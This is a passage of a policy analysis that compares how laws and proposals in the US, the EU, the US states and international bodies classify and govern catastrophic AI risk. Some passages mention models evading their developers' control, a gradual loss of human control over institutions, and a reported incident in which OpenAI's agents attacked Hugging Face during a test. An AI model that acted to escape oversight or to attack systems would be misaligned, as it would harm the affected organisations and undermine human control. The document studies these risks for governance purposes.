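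Thinking about AI as a complex system gives reasons for both positions. A variety of independent models would be less likely to all fail together, but publishing a model's weights is an irreversible experiment. Openness also doesn't guarantee variety, since a thousand companies could adapt the same free model, and its developer could not force them to fix a flaw.

Much of the dispute is about time. Suppose defenders need 18 months to protect themselves against a new hacking ability, and criminals get it from an open model after 6 months. Defenders are then exposed for

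18 − 6 = 12 months

Either delaying the open release by 6 months or speeding up the repairs by 6 months would halve this period, and doing both would eliminate it. A temporary delay that gives defenders early access could therefore appeal to both sides, provided someone uses the time to make repairs. But the delay would not help if the developer's own system escaped before the release, the case that most worries Scher and colleagues.

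Regulators should also ask how much risk releasing an open model would add to that from tools people already have, an approach known as the "marginal risk" framework. The first open model that could help a novice make a pathogen might be disastrous, but once several are available, another might change little. A rule against releasing such models therefore has to be in place before the first one is released.

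### One regulator or many

Treating AI as a weapon strengthens the case for a single strong authority that can keep secrets and act quickly. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of two members, the United States and China, because fewer members can change the rules faster. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer many regulators, ideally with some competition between them, so that one mistake does not affect everything. Kreienkamp and Pegram's complexity principles also favour overlapping bodies, provided those bodies coordinate enough to notice problems that cross sectors.

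The number of regulators may matter less than how they combine their decisions. Suppose each regulator has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of blocking a safe one, and they err independently.

| Arrangement | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 10% |
| Three regulators, all of which must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three regulators, any one of which can approve | 49% | 0.1% |

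With three regulators, requiring approval from all three is the safest rule in the table, and letting developers choose the friendliest regulator is the most dangerous. The advantage of requiring all three approvals disappears if the regulators rely on the same faulty test, because they would then make the same mistakes.

Different decisions might call for different arrangements. A single body could halt a dangerous training run, while separate regulators dealt with medicine, banking and transport. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) also suggests a national hub, modelled on the US National Counterterrorism Center, that would collect warnings and plan for emergencies without controlling AI development. The hub could notice the same fault in banks and hospitals, but another authority would have to order them to fix it.

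### Choosing a policy by its worst regret

A government that doesn't know whether AI is a weapon-like hazard or an ordinary technology can compare policies by their regret under each classification. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that classification. A cautious government could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule known as minimax regret.

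In this invented example, "restriction" means limits on chips, training and open weights; "resilience" means open release with stronger defences; and "adaptation" means temporary limits that a regulator revises. Each cell shows the loss, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI is weapon-like | AI is ordinary | AI is complex | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 20 (0) | 50 (40) | 40 (20) | 40 |
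| Resilience | 100 (80) | 10 (0) | 30 (10) | 80 |
| Adaptation | 50 (30) | 25 (15) | 20 (0) | 30 |

Adaptation has the smallest worst regret, although it is the best policy under only one classification. This result depends heavily on the losses. The next table shows the worst regret of each policy when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Restriction | Resilience | Adaptation | Smallest |
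|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 30 | Adaptation |
| Temporary limits come too late, so adaptation loses 90 if AI is weapon-like | 40 | 80 | 70 | Restriction |
| Restriction loses only 30 if AI is ordinary | 20 | 80 | 30 | Restriction |
| All losses are 100 times larger if AI is weapon-like | 40 | 8,000 | 3,000 | Restriction |
| No policy helps much if AI is weapon-like (losses of 90, 100 and 95) | 40 | 10 | 15 | Resilience |

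The compromise in the second row, temporary limits, might concentrate control in a few companies and still fail to contain a dangerous system. In this example, adaptation has the smallest worst-case regret only if its loss in the weapon-like case is below 60.

In the last row, resilience is the better choice even though AI is extremely dangerous, because regret measures only the difference that a choice could have made. A disaster that no policy could prevent hardly affects the result. Someone could therefore agree with Scher and colleagues about the danger but reject their treaty, expecting it to fail. People who argue about how to classify AI may really disagree about whether restrictions would work.

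Minimax regret also ignores probability, so it gives the same answer whether the weapon-like case has a 50% chance of being true or one in a million. This might appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. But minimax regret requires estimates of the losses each policy would cause, and they are equally doubtful about those. Another limitation is that the classifications overlap, since AI could be both weapon-like and complex.

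### Measures that help under every classification

Some measures are worth taking whichever classification is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call three of their four groups of resilience measures "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) recommends testing, incident reporting and crisis planning whether AI turns out to be overhyped, ordinary or superintelligent.

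| Measure | If AI is weapon-like | If AI is ordinary | If AI is complex | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns of escapes and thefts | Shows which products fail | Reveals failures that spread | Reveal what nobody noticed |
| Outside testing | Finds dangerous abilities | Finds faults before people rely on a product | Finds problems between agents, if testers run them together | Prove that a danger is absent |
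| Emergency exercises | Prepare officials for a loss of control | Prepare services for breakdowns | Expose hidden dependence between services | Stop a system that is already beyond control |
| Public database of AI developments | Helps to expose undeclared projects | Shows where people use AI | Shows which sectors share a model | See a well-hidden project |

Even these measures carry risks. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed could help attackers, and outside testers need access to secrets that a spy would want. The measures are also less useful when nobody has to act on the results. A tester who finds a dangerous ability can't delay the model's release without the developer's consent or legal authority.

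The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends deciding in advance how to respond to specific warning signs. It suggests tracking how long AI systems can work alone, how much AI research they do and how quickly people adopt them. It would also ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time. For example, a supporter of open release might agree to a ban on publishing the weights of any model that helped untrained volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Outside testers would have to run that trial before release.

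## How current laws and proposals classify AI

Before a government can require companies to look for catastrophic risks, it has to define them. Four laws contain definitions that could apply to advanced AI: a US federal Act of 2022, the European Union's AI Act, and state laws in California and New York. The definitions differ in how much harm counts, what may cause it, and whether it must all come from one incident.

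### The US Act of 2022

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, does not specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount. Congress gave pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples of threats, and added intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". It did not name AI, but RAND assessed AI under the Act.

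The Act defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction. A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would not be existential under this definition, though it could still be a global catastrophe.

The Act places no duties on AI companies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment and report to Congress every ten years. The first report was due in December 2023 and the next is due in 2033, an interval much better suited to supervolcanoes than to AI models, which change far more quickly.

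### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition has three main parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
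- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate smaller models. One criterion is reach, and the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

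A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include damage to democratic processes and concentration of power.

Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU definition for largely ignoring unpredictable cascades, but the text only partly supports this criticism. The definition covers harm that spreads from a model to the products built on it, which is a kind of cascade, and one of the Act's introductory notes mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. The code goes further and lists a risk's potential to trigger other systemic risks among the features that can make it systemic.

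Their criticism is stronger on unpredictability. A harm that has not happened, and that nobody could reasonably foresee, can count only because of the models' reach. The definition also ties every risk to advanced capabilities. If thousands of simple trading agents copied one another and caused a market crash, the crash would probably fall outside the definition, because it would result from their interaction rather than from any model's unusual ability.

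A foreseeability condition is hard to avoid, because a company can't assess a danger nobody has imagined. But regulators could make more cascades foreseeable by requiring developers to test many agents together.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a much more precise definition. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

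- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This duty matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened inside AI companies.

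New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. An amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 repealed that text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the state now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

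The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the higher fine is at most 0.6% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

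| | US Act of 2022 | EU AI Act and code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | Significant impact on the EU market | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Causes | Any, including emerging technologies | Advanced capabilities of general-purpose models | Help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, evading control |
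| Must one incident cause it? | No | No | Yes |
| Models covered | Any | Usually above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has duties | Federal officials | Developers | Developers |
| Main duties | Assess and report every ten years | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents |

The states' threshold of 50 deaths is far below the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered clearly a global catastrophe. A low threshold is reasonable for laws that mostly require planning and disclosure, since a failure that could kill 60 people may be an early sign of a much larger one. But the laws impose the same duties for a risk of 51 deaths as for a risk of extinction. Developers may define their own risk tiers, but neither state requires them to.

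Both states expect to revise their laws. From 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. Its instructions do not mention the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-death threshold and single-incident requirement could remain even if the law came to cover different companies. From 2028, New York's new AI office can recommend any change to that state's law.

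### An AI-assisted pathogen release

Suppose a small group follows a model's advice to alter a virus, releases it at an airport and causes a pandemic. All four laws cover this risk. Congress named severe pandemics in the 2022 Act, and the EU code names biological weapons. Under the California and New York laws, the release would most naturally count as one incident, even if people died in many countries over several years.

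The case could still fall outside the state laws if the model had only repeated published papers. Neither state counts a risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer would have a weaker claim to this exception if the model had spent weeks correcting the group's laboratory mistakes, because textbooks don't provide that kind of help.

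A model might also use too little computation to be covered. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that used just over 10²⁶ operations today could be matched next year by one that used about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The new model would fall below the states' threshold, but equally capable models would stay above the EU's for roughly another year.

A smaller attack, such as a release that killed 60 people in one city, would exceed the states' threshold but would not be a global catastrophe under the 2022 Act.

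A law can cover a dangerous model without giving anyone the power to stop its release. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, though this would not recover open weights that people had already downloaded. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure.

### A slow loss of control over institutions

Suppose that over fifteen years, banks, courts and ministries hand most of their decisions to AI because it is cheaper and usually better, and the staff who could overrule it retire. The models work as instructed and no single day stands out as a disaster, but eventually people can no longer change what these institutions do.

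California's and New York's definitions do not cover this case. It involves no single incident, the models do none of the three things listed, and losing influence over a ministry is not death, injury or property damage.

The single-incident rule can exclude large harms of a kind the law lists. If unsupervised agents committed 5,000 thefts of $1 million each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the $1 billion threshold. The law would cover the thefts only if a court treated them as one incident. Lawmakers could fix this by having the law count related harms over a year together, but it would still not cover institutions that worked smoothly without human control.

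The 2022 Act might cover the scenario, because a permanent loss of human control would arguably "set back" civilisation even if nobody died. However, the words "events or incidents" fit a gradual trend poorly. At best, officials would assess the trend once or twice in the fifteen years.

The EU definition comes closest to covering this scenario, since it includes harm to society as a whole, and the code mentions the concentration of power. But the code's "loss of control" refers to people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. In this scenario, people could shut down any one model, and a competitor's model would replace it.

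The EU's duties fit the scenario even less well, because if twenty developers each supplied a twentieth of the systems, each could truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change very little. The AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses are closer to a remedy because they require human oversight of some AI in courts and public services, regardless of the model.

| Definition | Pathogen release | Slow loss of control |
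|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | Covered if the harm is global | Arguably covered |
| EU AI Act and code | Covered | Partly covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, with exceptions | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with the same exceptions | Not covered |

Regulators could therefore enforce the state laws perfectly and still do nothing about accumulative risk.

### Three proposals in Congress

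By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
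| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat); Jay Obernolte (Republican) co-led the original | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in July, revised by Trahan in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
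| Main control | Published safety plans and outside review | Approval before release | Government safety standards and limits on growth |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft it was based on closely followed those laws on safety plans and transparency reports. As Restrepo (2026) explains in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, the July version used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but let officials change it, and it required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. The approach assumes that companies can find most dangers themselves if outsiders check their work.

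Trahan's revision mainly changed what would happen to state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas. In November she published a summary of the revision, which would keep stricter state laws in place, but she had not released the revised text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The original had been waiting for a hearing since the summer, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

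Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers do for medicines. This approach relies on testers being able to detect dangers in the finished model. They can check in advance whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but they are much less likely to catch dangers that arise when agents interact, unless they run many agents together.

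The SAFE AI Act draft is based on a wider view of where danger comes from. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

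The proposal's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the computing power used for training kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs would by then use 8 to 11 times as much of it.

The emergency powers in these proposals are for sudden danger. The original FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A slow loss of control might never become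 imminent, or might become so only when people could no longer reverse it.

Small wording choices can also make a bill fail to cover a danger that lawmakers have already seen. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

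Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, rather than manage AI development as these other measures do. Their proposal needs no threshold for deaths because it would prohibit the system itself, but its success would depend on officials recognising superintelligence before someone built it.

None of these proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to pass such bills, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until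 31 December to hire external auditors.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

International commitments are much less specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

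The Paris Call comes closest to treating AI as an ordinary technology, because signatories can keep developing it as long as they test it and share information about failures. Shared warnings would help with complex risks, since one country might recognise a failure before it spread to another. But without a common definition of a serious incident, one company might report every escaped agent and another only those that hurt someone.

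Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera describes his call as a request rather than a draft treaty, so the proposed framework does not yet fit any one classification. Governments could use it to inspect data centres, as they inspect nuclear sites, or only to collect incident reports. Collecting reports would be far easier to agree on within a year, but would do far less to stop a dangerous training run.

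### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

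Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If L is the model's average loss, calculated with natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Cutting the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers the perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. The measure's one real advantage is that developers can forecast a model's loss, so they could tell in advance whether a training run was likely to cross a limit.

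Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to what the model can do. Language models overtook people at predicting text years ago, long before they could match them at most work, so a better-than-human score is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ widely in how well they write malware or plan.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could divide text into longer pieces, which would raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a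 model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but they don't rule out agreed limits. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities, including some that independent testers keep secret.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different kind of limit on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations of models a year. Officials could check a date more easily than a model's overall ability, but one generation could still bring a very large advance.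 A wait helps only if researchers use the time to look for faults and someone can extend it if they find any.

### Where the classifications mix

The table gives a rough judgement of which classification each law or proposal fits best.

| Law or proposal | Best fit | What it takes from other classifications |
|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | One hazard among many | Concern about "systemic failure", which suits complex risks |
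| EU AI Act and code | Complex risk | Testing duties for an ordinary product; a list of weapon-like dangers |
| California and New York | Weapon-like hazard in the definition | Disclosure duties that suit an ordinary technology |
| FRONTIER Act | Ordinary technology | Emergency powers for a weapon-like hazard |
| MONITOR Act | Weapon-like hazard | Testing similar to that for medicines |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Weapon-like hazard | Limits on growth for a complex risk; liability for an ordinary product |
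| Paris Call | Ordinary technology | Shared warnings, which help with complex risks |
| UN request | None yet | Depends on what governments agree |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Weapon-like hazard | Limits that people revise, as in adaptive governance |
| Amodei's outline | Complex risk | Government power to block a weapon-like system |

It can be sensible for a law to combine different measures, because AI may pose several kinds of risk at once. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would use emergency orders for sudden dangers and liability for ordinary failures.

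The laws in California and New York are harder to defend because they define the danger in terms of weapons, autonomous attacks and models escaping their developers' control, yet rely mostly on developers to publish plans and report safety incidents. A developer that found a serious risk of mass death would have to disclose a summary of its assessment, but these laws would prevent it from releasing the model only if its own safety plan ruled out release.
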